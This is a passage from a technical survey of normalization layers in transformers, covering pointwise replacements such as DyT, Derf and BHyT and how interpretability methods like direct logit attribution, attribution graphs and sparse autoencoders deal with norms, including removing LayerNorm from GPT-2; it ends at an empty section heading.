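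The learned α partly replaces the rescaling that a norm does. When Zhu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, α closely followed the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. But all tokens share one α, so it can't adjust to a single token with unusually large entries, and the tanh squashes those instead.

### LLaMA models with up to 70 billion parameters

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models of four sizes on 200 billion tokens each, once with RMSNorm and once with DyT.

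| Parameters | Training loss, RMSNorm | Training loss, DyT |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 13 billion | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 34 billion | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Average scores on 15 benchmarks were identical at every size. DyT cut the 7B model's forward-pass time by 7.8 percent because it computes no statistics. The 70B models were far from fully trained, though, because they were trained on 200 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter. In the 7B comparison of Pre-LN designs, DyT matched Pre-LN's perplexity and had much smaller massive activations but more attention sinks.

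For language models, Zhu and colleagues had to add a learned scale after the embedding and choose the starting value of α carefully. The best starting value depended on the model's width and the layer's location, but hardly on the model's depth.

| Width | Best starting α before attention | Best starting α elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
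| 8,192 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The values for the four LLaMA models came from training each size on 30 billion tokens with different settings. RMSNorm has no such setting, so DyT matched it only after an additional search.

Zhu and colleagues also tested DyT with parts removed, but only in vision transformers. With the full version of DyT, the base-size model reached 82.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Removing α lowered this to 81.1 percent. Without the tanh, leaving only α and the usual gain and bias, the model reached 61.0 percent and then diverged. Two other squashing functions trained stably but did slightly worse than tanh.

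### The search that led to Derf

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested which properties a pointwise function needs to replace normalization. They started with functions like tanh, changed one property at a time, and tried each version in a vision transformer. The unmodified functions reached 82.3 to 82.6 percent accuracy.

| Property | Example of a violation | Result |
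|---|---|---|
| Centred on zero | Error function (erf) shifted up by 1 | 81.6% |
| Centred on zero | Error function shifted up by 2 | training failed |
| Bounded | Straight line | training failed |
| Responsive near zero | Flat between −3 and 3 | training failed |
| Always rising or always falling | Sine | 81.6% |

Bounding the function helped but was not strictly necessary. Models still trained with functions that grow as slowly as a logarithm, and clipping those functions raised accuracy by about 0.2 points.

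Chen and colleagues then collected functions with all four properties and compared them on image classification and image generation. The error function, a rescaled version of the cumulative normal distribution, did best on both. It resembles tanh but levels off sooner. With a learned shift s, it became Derf:

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x_i+s)+\beta_i .$$

The table shows one model from each domain. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

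| Domain | Measure | Original norm | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ViT-L) | Accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| Image generation (DiT-XL) | FID | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| Speech (wav2vec 2.0 Large) | Loss | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| DNA (Caduceus) | Accuracy | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| Language (GPT-2, 124 million parameters) | Loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

Derf beat the norm in every domain except language, where it tied even though Chen and colleagues tuned the starting α for the language model. They did not test a larger one.

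Outside language modelling, Derf outperforms normalization despite fitting the training data less closely. After training, Chen and colleagues switched off random regularization and measured the loss on the training data again. In every model they tested, the loss was lowest with normalization, higher with Derf and highest with DyT. They conclude that pointwise functions generalize better, probably because they can't adapt to the statistics of each input, which limits overfitting. This would also explain the tie in language modelling, because large language models train on most of their text only once or a few times and so overfit little.

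### Weaker results in 2026

Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, tested this by varying the amount of training text. Verma trained a GPT-2-style model with 64 million parameters for 5,000 steps on either 1 million or 118 million different tokens, repeating the smaller set about 160 times. On the smaller set, the LayerNorm version memorized the text, with a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38. DyT limited the memorization and had a validation loss of 6.82. With 118 million tokens, LayerNorm did better, with a loss of 3.63 compared with 4.31 for DyT.

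DyT was worse on the larger dataset at all five model sizes up to 3.78 billion parameters, by 10 to 28 percent. A LayerNorm model with heavy dropout, a standard regularization method, had about the same loss as DyT, as one would expect if DyT acts as a regularizer. All these models were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so the gap may be a different size in normal training.

Verma also found that DyT was unstable in small Llama-style models, where two of six runs barely improved on their initial loss. When Verma replaced SwiGLU with a GELU feed-forward module, all three runs trained. When Verma removed either of two other Llama components, two of three runs failed in each case. The multiplication in SwiGLU can produce large activations and push later DyT layers into the flat part of the tanh.

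The optimizer also matters. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained 1-billion-parameter Llama-style models on about a billion tokens, with three seeds per setting. The table shows validation loss.

| Function | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| DyT | 4.20 | 3.54 |
| Derf | 4.19 | 4.29 |

With Adam, both replacements had a loss about 0.3 higher than normalization, or about 36 percent higher perplexity. With Muon, Derf's gap was much larger. Muon made the weights grow about twice as large, and in the last layer 83 percent of the error function's outputs were within 1 percent of its limits, compared with 10 percent under Adam. Near those limits, inputs as different as 10 and 100 give the same output. Training never crashed, so a short trial could easily miss the problem. Lowering Derf's starting α from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced its loss with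 Muon to 3.51.

The starting values may also explain part of DyT's deficit. Abouzeid used 0.5 before attention and 0.3 before feed-forward modules in a model of width 2,048, but Zhu and colleagues had found that 1.0 and 0.5 worked best at that width.

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, offers a theoretical reason for this sensitivity. In a randomly initialized model, the variance q of the stream grows in proportion to depth with either LayerNorm or a tanh-like function. On the way back, each feed-forward sublayer multiplies the average squared gradient by approximately

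$$1+\frac{c}{q}\ \text{ with LayerNorm},\qquad 1+\frac{c}{\sqrt q}\ \text{ with DyT or Derf},$$

where c depends on the initial weights and, for DyT and Derf, on α. LayerNorm divides the gradient by the size of the whole vector. A tanh-like function passes gradients mainly through entries near zero, and the share of such entries shrinks only as $1/\sqrt q$. If q equals the number of the sublayer and c is 0.1 in both cases, the product over 100 sublayers is about 1.7 with LayerNorm and 6.3 with the tanh-like function, and the gap widens with depth.

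A smaller α reduces c. In Alekseev's experiments with vision transformers, Derf models with a smaller α trained stably over a wider range of learning rates and depths. The theory applies only to the start of training.

### Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent

Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, keep the tanh but bring back a statistic of each token's vector. Their function, BHyT, replaces the learned α with a value computed from the input:

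$$\mathrm{BHyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\right).$$

They set κ to 10, which guarantees that at least 99 percent of the tanh's inputs lie between −λ and λ. With the λ of 2 they use before attention, the vector (100, 1, −1, 1) becomes (0.38, 0.004, −0.004, 0.004). This is close to RMSNorm's output divided by five, so BHyT behaves much like an RMSNorm that also caps extreme entries.

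The table shows the loss on held-out text. The two smaller models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while the 3B results come from a shorter run.

| Parameters | RMSNorm | Peri-LN | DyT | BHyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 million | 3.216 | 3.219 | 3.299 | 3.207 |
| 1 billion | 2.877 | 2.884 | 2.894 | 2.802 |
| 3 billion | 3.180 | 3.142 | 3.855 | 3.107 |

BHyT had the lowest loss at every size and trained slightly faster than RMSNorm. DyT was close to RMSNorm at 1 billion parameters but far behind at 3 billion. That gap probably overstates its weakness, because Byun and colleagues started α at 0.2 and 0.05, the values Zhu and colleagues found for models with 34 and 70 billion parameters. Still, DyT was clearly harder to tune. Its best learning rate was the lowest in the search, and higher rates made the variance of the stream grow sharply with depth.

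The 2026 tests all use much smaller models than Zhu and colleagues' largest, and none repeats their search for α at each model size. DyT may therefore be able to match RMSNorm in large language models, but developers can't expect the same result from simply swapping it in.

### Separate channels, but no exact sum

For analysis, the main benefit of DyT is that a module's write to some channels no longer changes how the next module reads the others. In the earlier example of (3, 1, −1, 1), adding 6 to the fourth channel more than halved RMSNorm's output in the first channel. With DyT and an α of 0.5, the first channel's output stays at 0.91.

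Within a channel, however, the output for two contributions together is not the sum of their separate outputs. Suppose α is 0.5 and two modules each write 2 to the same channel. Either one alone gives tanh(1), or 0.76. Together they give tanh(2), or 0.96, rather than 1.52.

A researcher could freeze DyT the same way as a norm, by recording the ratio of output to input and treating it as a constant. A norm needs one ratio per token, but DyT needs one for each channel of each token, or 4,096 per token in a model of that width. In the example, where two modules each write 2, the ratio is 0.24 and each module gets credit for 0.48. The credits add up exactly to the output of 0.96, but removing one module would lower the output by only 0.20, so the frozen calculation overstates its effect by a factor of 2.4. If each module wrote 0.2 instead, the error would be about 1 percent.

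How well freezing works therefore depends on how many activations lie on the flat parts of the curve. Verma counted an activation as saturated if αx was above 2 or below −2. By this measure, 23 percent of activations were saturated in the 64-million-parameter model trained on 118 million tokens, and 49 percent in the one trained on 1 million tokens. Frozen norms have a similar problem, but only when the removed component makes up much of the vector's length.

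Folding can move DyT's gain and bias into the next weight matrices, as in Pre-LN, but the tanh remains, including before the unembedding. Direct logit attribution is therefore no easier than with a norm. A purely linear replacement, which researchers have fitted to trained GPT-2 models, avoids this problem.

DyT also squashes each channel separately, so unlike RMSNorm before its gain, it changes a vector's direction as well as its length. With an α of 0.5, it turns (4, 1) into (0.96, 0.46), and the angle to the first axis grows from 14° to 26°. A feature that researchers have identified as a direction in the residual stream can therefore have a different direction after DyT, and the size of the change depends on what other features add to the same channels.

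For the same reason, rotating the stream and adjusting the weight matrices to compensate no longer gives an equivalent model. With RMSNorm and a single gain, the special role of the channels came from the optimizer, but DyT builds it into the architecture. This might help researchers if it led features to line up with single channels. The experiments above measured loss, accuracy and saturation, so they don't show whether this happens.

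BHyT has the disadvantages of both approaches, a shared divisor and a tanh, although its tanh is nearly linear for most entries. Its divisors are somewhat easier to freeze than RMSNorm's. To save time, BHyT measures the vector's size only once per layer, before attention, and estimates the size after attention by adding a constant computed from the weights. Removing an attention head therefore changes the divisors in later layers, but not the feed-forward module's divisor in the same layer.

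### DyT and sparse autoencoders in SCALAR

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon et al., 2025) used DyT because its derivative is simple. The paper studied connections between the features of two sparse autoencoders, one before and one after part of a model. Jacobian SAEs, an existing method, penalize the derivatives of later features with respect to earlier ones, so that each later feature depends on few earlier ones. If a norm lies between the two autoencoders, the calculation has to include the norm's derivative.

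Changing one input channel of DyT affects only one output channel. For a text of 1,024 tokens in a model as wide as GPT-2 Small (768 channels), DyT therefore has about 790,000 nonzero derivatives. LayerNorm has about 600 million, because every input channel affects every output channel of the same token. Fillingham and colleagues considered this too demanding for training. However, a few vectors per token describe LayerNorm's derivative completely, so a program wouldn't have to store every entry.

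They took a four-layer model with only 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, and fine-tuned it to use DyT in place of LayerNorm. Their benchmark, also called SCALAR, removes connections between features and tracks how much the model's predictions change. A lower score means fewer connections matter. Across feed-forward modules, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5 percent lower in total than ordinary ones, doing better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. These scores exclude the DyT layer in front of each module, so they don't measure the benefit of the simpler derivative.

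Fillingham and colleagues' own method, the Staircase SAE, lets later autoencoders reuse features from earlier layers. Its score across feed-forward sublayers, including DyT and the skip path, was 60 percent lower relative to the number of possible connections and 19 percent lower in absolute terms. Across whole layers, the relative score was 63 percent lower, but the absolute score was 29 percent higher because Staircase SAEs have more features to connect. Fillingham and colleagues compared types of autoencoder, not the model's features before and after replacing normalization with DyT, so whether DyT itself makes features or circuits easier to interpret remains untested.

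## How researchers analyse models with the normalization left in place

Most interpretability researchers study existing models, so they have to work around the norms. For Pre-LN models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, they usually fold the linear parts of each norm into the neighbouring weights and freeze the remaining divisor. Freezing works well for most components on a single input but misses those that act by changing the divisor.

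### Folding leaves only the divisor

In a Pre-LN model, a module multiplies the output of its input norm by a weight matrix W and may add a bias b. For LayerNorm, the result is

$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)+b=\frac{W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,x}{\sigma}+(W\beta+b),\qquad C=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where C is the matrix that subtracts the mean. A researcher can compute W diag(γ) C and Wβ + b once and use them in place of W and b. With RMSNorm, only the gain needs folding.

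With gains (2, 1, 1, 1) and biases (0.5, 0, 0, 0), LayerNorm turns the earlier vector (3, 1, −1, 1) into about (3.33, 0, −1.41, 0), so a neuron with input weights (1, 0, 0, 1) receives 3.33. Folding the norm multiplies the neuron's weights by the gains, giving (2, 0, 0, 1), and then subtracts their mean of 0.75, giving (1.25, −0.75, −0.75, 0.25). The dot product of these folded weights with the original vector is 4. Dividing by the vector's standard deviation of 1.41 and adding the folded bias of 0.5 gives 3.33 again.

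The standard deviation still depends on the mean, but folding can remove this dependence too. If the centering matrix C is also folded into every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the stream always has a mean of zero, and its standard deviation equals its root mean square. The model's outputs don't change, because every norm would have subtracted the mean anyway. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains that the only operation left is division by a number proportional to the length of the stream vector.

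### Direct logit attribution

Folding the final norm into the unembedding gives each vocabulary token y a weight vector $w_y$ and a constant $b_y$. The stream is a plain sum, so if $c_i$ is the vector that component i wrote and S is the final divisor, the output logit is

$$\mathrm{logit}_y=b_y+\sum_i\frac{w_y\cdot c_i}{S}.$$

Each term is the direct effect of one component, and calculating these terms is called direct logit attribution. A single run of the model gives the terms for every head and neuron, and together with the constant they add up exactly to the logit. They don't include a component's indirect effects through later modules.

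They also leave out the component's influence on S. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), one component wrote (0, 4), and the output direction $w_y$ is (1, 0). To keep the numbers simple, let the norm divide by the vector's length, which is 5. The logit is then 3/5, or 0.6. The component wrote nothing along the output direction, so its direct effect is 0. Without the component, the vector would be (3, 0), with length 3, and the logit would be 3/3, or 1. The component's true effect is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, because it made the divisor larger.

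A full gradient, which includes the change in the divisor, comes much closer here, giving the component a credit of −0.38. But it gives the rest of the vector a credit of +0.38, so the credits sum to zero. This always happens with a norm, because rescaling the whole vector doesn't change the normalized result. Gradient credits therefore can't add up to a logit of 0.6, whereas frozen credits can.

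As with heads that share an output norm in Peri-LN, the error is large only if the component supplies much of the vector's squared length. Here it supplies 64 percent, and removing it multiplies every other contribution by 1.67. For a perpendicular component that supplies 1 percent, the factor would be 1.005. Researchers can measure the typical error directly with GPT-2 models whose LayerNorm was removed after training.

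### Neurons that control confidence through the norm

Some neurons in real models work much like the component in the example. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which earlier researchers had found in GPT-2. These neurons are in the last feed-forward module and have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the neurons are probably useful in some other way.

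The unembedding of GPT-2 Small turns 768 channels into 50,257 logits, yet about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found them by applying a singular value decomposition to the unembedding. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions.

Writing to the residual stream in a direction that favours no token makes the stream vector longer. The final norm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between logits. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. Doubling the divisor halves the logits and gives about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The same token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident in it.

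To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set individual neurons to their average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured how much the loss changed, once with the final divisor recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor made the change much smaller, and for some of them it removed most of the effect.

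Researchers have found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In both GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B, the neurons that wrote most strongly to directions with little direct effect on the logits were also those whose effect depended most on the norm. These neurons reduce the model's confidence when a text repeats an earlier passage, which limits the loss if the repetition suddenly ends. Direct logit attribution would attribute almost none of this effect to them. Models without LayerNorm allow a further test because they have no divisor for the neurons to change.

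### The norm's part in self-repair

Researchers often test a component's importance by ablation, which means replacing its output with zeros, its average output or its output on an unrelated text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, something else in the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda showed that the final norm alone can cause it. Suppose ablation changes the divisor from S to S′ and the head's direct effect by ΔD, and no other component responds. Then

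$$\Delta\mathrm{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D .$$

Even a small change in the divisor matters, because the first term scales with the whole logit. With a logit of 15, a ΔD of −0.5 and an S/S′ of 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so the normalization offsets more than half of the 0.51 drop.

Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and so shrinks the norm's divisor, because the output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Pythia runs each layer's attention and feed-forward modules in parallel, so only the final norm comes after this head. On the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest, the divisor shrank in 91 percent of cases when they replaced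 the head's output with its output on unrelated text, in 99 percent when they used its average output, and in all cases when they used zeros. For another last-layer head, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token.

Across models, they estimate that the norm may account for about 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects. Later modules account for the rest. For example, some feed-forward neurons normally cancel part of what earlier components wrote, but stop when those components are ablated. The 30 percent is only a rough average because the amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token.

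*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) tested a case in which researchers already knew most of the heads involved. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", mostly through three attention heads that write this name to the output. Removing all three reduced Mary's logit lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads to the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to +0.39.

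The researchers looked for backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed. They then ranked the heads by how much the effect of ablation grew when the main heads were removed. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.941). When they repeated the ablations with every LayerNorm divisor frozen at its value in the intact model, the AUC rose to 0.983.

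With frozen divisors, the backups kept 81 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to clearly below zero. This is probably because a smaller divisor enlarges every remaining contribution, including those of heads that play no part in the repair. Freezing the divisors removes this enlargement and makes the real backups easier to find.

In both studies, the norm plays a smaller part than the model's other components, but the numbers aren't directly comparable. Rushing and Nanda estimated the norm's share of the repaired logit for many heads on ordinary text. Gong and colleagues' 19 percent is the share of the growth in the backups' ablation effects that was lost, for eight heads in one model on one task.

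### Attribution graphs freeze every norm

For direct logit attribution, researchers only need to freeze the final norm, but to follow a computation through several layers, they also have to freeze the norms inside the model. A 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced one output on one prompt. The nodes are features, input tokens, output logits and reconstruction errors, and the connections are linear effects of one node on another. To make these effects linear, the method freezes all norm divisors and attention patterns and replaces the feed-forward modules with transcoders.

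Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied the method to image-generating transformers. They make three substitutions, none of which changes the model's output on the input being studied:

1. Each LayerNorm still subtracts the mean but divides by the standard deviation recorded on this input.
2. Each attention module uses the recorded attention weights, so its output is linear in the values.
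3. A transcoder replaces each feed-forward module, and a recorded error term makes up the difference between the two.

They then choose a target feature and run one backward pass to get the gradient g of the target's input with respect to the residual stream at an earlier layer. If a source feature at that layer has activation $z_i$ and writes in the direction $v_i$, its contribution is

$$A_i=z_i\,(g\cdot v_i),$$

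leaving out a factor specific to these image models. All contributions together add up exactly to the target's input, apart from a constant. Removing weak connections makes the graph about ten times smaller and raises the average error of this sum by about 4 percentage points.

The sum is exact only for the model with frozen parts. A feature that mainly changes a divisor gets little credit, just as in direct logit attribution. Freezing attention patterns leaves out even more. According to another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, these graphs omit the computation inside attention, so they show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended there. In Peri-LN models such as Gemma 2, researchers also have to freeze the norm on each module's output.

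Researchers can also build such graphs without transcoders. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds them from the individual feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The method leaves the forward pass unchanged and treats nonlinear functions as constant multipliers only when it calculates gradients. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it recovered the two steps that earlier studies had found by hand, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

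### When a frozen divisor is good enough

Researchers can check these graphs by intervening on the model, because a graph that had missed most of the computation would be a poor guide to which features matter. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two graphs for each prompt in Gemma-2-2B, one to explain the predicted token and one to explain an internal measure of a concept such as toxicity. Removing features that appeared only in the token graph changed the prediction in 92 to 100 percent of cases. Removing features that appeared only in the concept graph changed it in none of the cases for toxicity and in 25 percent for truthfulness.

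Mazur and colleagues changed selected features and let the rest of the image model run normally, with its norms recomputed. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected an object's default colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time.

These results support freezing for its most common use, finding what determines a model's prediction on one input. For the final norm, we would also expect this mathematically, because its divisor scales all logits by the same factor and so, apart from the constant $b_y$, can't change which token ranks first. The divisor can still change the probabilities, so freezing it hides the neurons that control confidence.

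The objection that freezing the divisor hides a real mechanism is therefore correct, but it matters only for some questions. Frozen contributions describe how the model put a logit together, but they don't predict what happens when a component is missing and are a poor basis for studying uncertainty. Researchers studying either of these should recompute the divisor.

At the final norm, this takes very little work. If x is the final vector and c is what the component wrote, the squared length without the component is

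$$\|x-c\|^2=\|x\|^2-2\,x\cdot c+\|c\|^2 .$$

In the worked example this is 25 − 32 + 16 = 9, which gives the correct length of 3. For components in earlier layers, the formula captures only the direct effect on the final norm, because later modules would also respond. Researchers can run the ablation for these components twice, once with frozen divisors and once with recomputed ones, and compare the results. A large difference means the component acts through the norm.

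### Vector length and sparse autoencoders

Differences in vector length cause a problem for sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually train on the residual stream, before the next norm has removed those differences. The encoder scores each feature by the dot product of the stream vector $x$ with the feature's weights $w_i$, so a longer vector gets higher scores. Rescaling all activations by one constant, as Gemma Scope does, leaves the differences between tokens in place.

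Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A token with the vector (3, 4) points in exactly that direction and scores 5. A token with the vector (40, −5) points about 60° away from it but scores 20. Many SAEs keep only the highest scores and set the rest to zero, so the second token is more likely to activate the feature. But normalization would rescale both vectors to the same length before the next sublayer.

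Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with

$$s_i=e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x,w_i)+b_i,$$

where training learns the exponent a. If a is 1, the score is an ordinary dot product up to scale, and if a is 0, only direction counts. In one version all features share a single exponent, and in another each feature has its own. The table compares both with a standard SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features and 500 million training tokens. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a labelled concept, averaged over eight datasets.

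| Measure | Standard | Shared exponent | Exponent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Features judged interpretable by a language model | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Learned exponent a | – | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |

With an exponent for each feature, probing accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points at the same reconstruction quality. The share of interpretable features hardly changed, but the new dictionary covers more of the tested concepts. Most features of the standard SAE had no counterpart in the cosine version, and 86 percent of these unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. On those tokens, the standard SAE's reconstructions were on average 9.5 times as long as the original vectors.

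The small exponents are weaker evidence than they appear, because both versions started at zero. Length also matters to the model, because in a Pre-LN stream a longer vector turns less when later modules add to it. But direction matters far more. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped only the lengths.

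The gain also varies between models and tasks. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and the standard SAE did 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment in Qwen3-8B. In three models with LayerNorm (two Pythia models and Falcon-7B), cosine scoring lost its advantage in deep layers. The reason is still unclear. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's mean subtraction preserves some information about length, but this is unlikely because LayerNorm returns the same output when every entry of a vector doubles.

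The scale of individual directions affects SAEs as well. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the unembedding, which amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second when an SAE learns to reconstruct the logits. In synthetic data with known features, removing this scaling improved the SAE's recovery of those features from 0.51 to 0.91 in one setting but worsened it in another, depending on how the data had been generated. A norm's gain also rescales directions, so folding it doesn't change the model's output but could change what an SAE learns from the normalized activations.

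### Normalizing features one at a time

Some methods interpret SAE features from the weights alone, so they have no recorded divisor to freeze. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, take the direction that a feature writes to the residual stream, pass it through the next attention norm by itself, and multiply it by a head's query or key matrix. This indicates how the feature might affect where the head attends. When the model runs, however, the norm acts on the sum of all active features.

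To test whether this changes the ranking of features, Liu and Deng compared scores with and without the separate normalization for 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation in a layer ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 for queries and from 0.88 to 0.98 for keys, so the order stayed largely the same.

They didn't compare either ranking with one that uses the norm the model applies in context, which would have required running the model on text. At a single token, all features are divided by the same norm, so holding it fixed can't change the order of their contributions. The unnormalized ranking is therefore a reasonable substitute, except for features that noticeably change the norm.

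Liu and Deng also removed features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B while the models were running. They compared pairs of features of similar size that were active at the same token, where their method had linked only one of the two to a particular head's queries. Removing the linked feature changed the head's attention more than removing the other in 93 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer.

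## Removing LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models

Freezing LayerNorm's divisor only approximates the original model, but fine-tuning can produce a model in which the divisor really is constant. Researchers have used this approach to replace every LayerNorm in all four GPT-2 models with a linear function, which slightly increased the loss. Direct logit attribution is exact in the resulting models, but attribution patching, another common method, is no more accurate than before. The models also differ from the originals in several ways, so findings may not transfer between them.

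### One divisor for all tokens

In most of GPT-2's residual stream, the standard deviation varies little between inputs. The exceptions are the first token and the end-of-text token, whose vectors are much longer. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, therefore tried replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average $\bar\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta .$$

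Subtracting the mean is linear, so folding can absorb this whole function into the next weight matrix. With gains of one, biases of zero and a $\bar\sigma$ of 1.5, the earlier vector (3, 1, −1, 1) becomes (1.33, 0, −1.33, 0), close to LayerNorm's (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). But if the vector were ten times as long, LayerNorm's output would stay the same and FakeLN's would be ten times as large.

Heimersheim fine-tuned GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and replaced one norm at a time, since replacing them all at once broke the model beyond repair. The loss jumped after each replacement, and further training brought it back down before the next one.

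The order in which the norms are removed matters. Heimersheim first replaced the norms before the feed-forward modules, then those before the queries and keys, then those before the values, and finally the last norm in the model. GPT-2 uses one norm for queries, keys and values, but treating the values separately made training more stable. Heimersheim's earlier post on the same work, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, describes a run that began with the final norm. The loss rose sharply and had fallen only to 3.138 after 400 steps, though this run also skipped the usual initial fine-tuning. The first token and, for the values, the end-of-text token had their own larger constant until near the end of training.

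Fine-tuning the best model took about two hours on one GPU. Its loss on OpenWebText was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 small that Heimersheim fine-tuned in the same way but with LayerNorm. On the Pile, a large collection of text and code, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, and doesn't expect developers to accept this in a commercial model. The goal was a research model that is almost as good as GPT-2 small and easier to analyze.

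### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The original procedure worked for the small and medium models, but gradients exploded in the large and XL models.

They made two changes. Heimersheim had computed the constants in advance, but standard deviations drift during fine-tuning, so a constant could be out of date by the time it replaced the norm. Baroni and colleagues kept updating each average until the moment of replacement. They also added a loss that evens out the standard deviations of different tokens just before the final norm:

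$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\operatorname*{mean}_{t}\,(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token t, and the target $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_t$ over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The mean in the loss includes those tokens, so the loss pulls their long vectors towards the typical length.

The table shows the schedule for the smallest and the largest model. Each step used about half a million tokens.

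| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Norms to replace | 37 | 145 |
| Feed-forward norms | steps 20–42 | steps 50–238 |
| Query-key norms | steps 44–66 | steps 242–430 |
| Value norms | steps 68–101 | steps 434–716 |
| Final norm | step 104 | step 722 |
| End of fine-tuning | step 300 | step 800 |
| Time on one GPU | 1.5 hours | 26 hours |

GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed less than three times as many steps to remove LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could scale further. In a LessWrong post with the same title as their paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they add that they don't have enough data for a reliable scaling law.

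Training remained fragile. Removing the feed-forward norms caused the largest temporary jumps in loss, but the runs that never recovered usually failed while the value norms were being replaced. The gradient sometimes grew over several steps and sometimes exploded in one. The team suspects that the constant didn't match the actual standard deviation, because the problem was worse with small batches, whose average can be unrepresentative.

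Attention sinks may explain why the value norms are the hardest to replace, since heads that use a sink rely on its value vector having little effect. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector is almost ten times as long as the others. With a constant divisor, its value vector would also be almost ten times too long, and every head that uses the sink would add that oversized vector to the stream. Queries and keys can get too long as well, but they act through the softmax, which limits the attention weights.

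### The cost in loss

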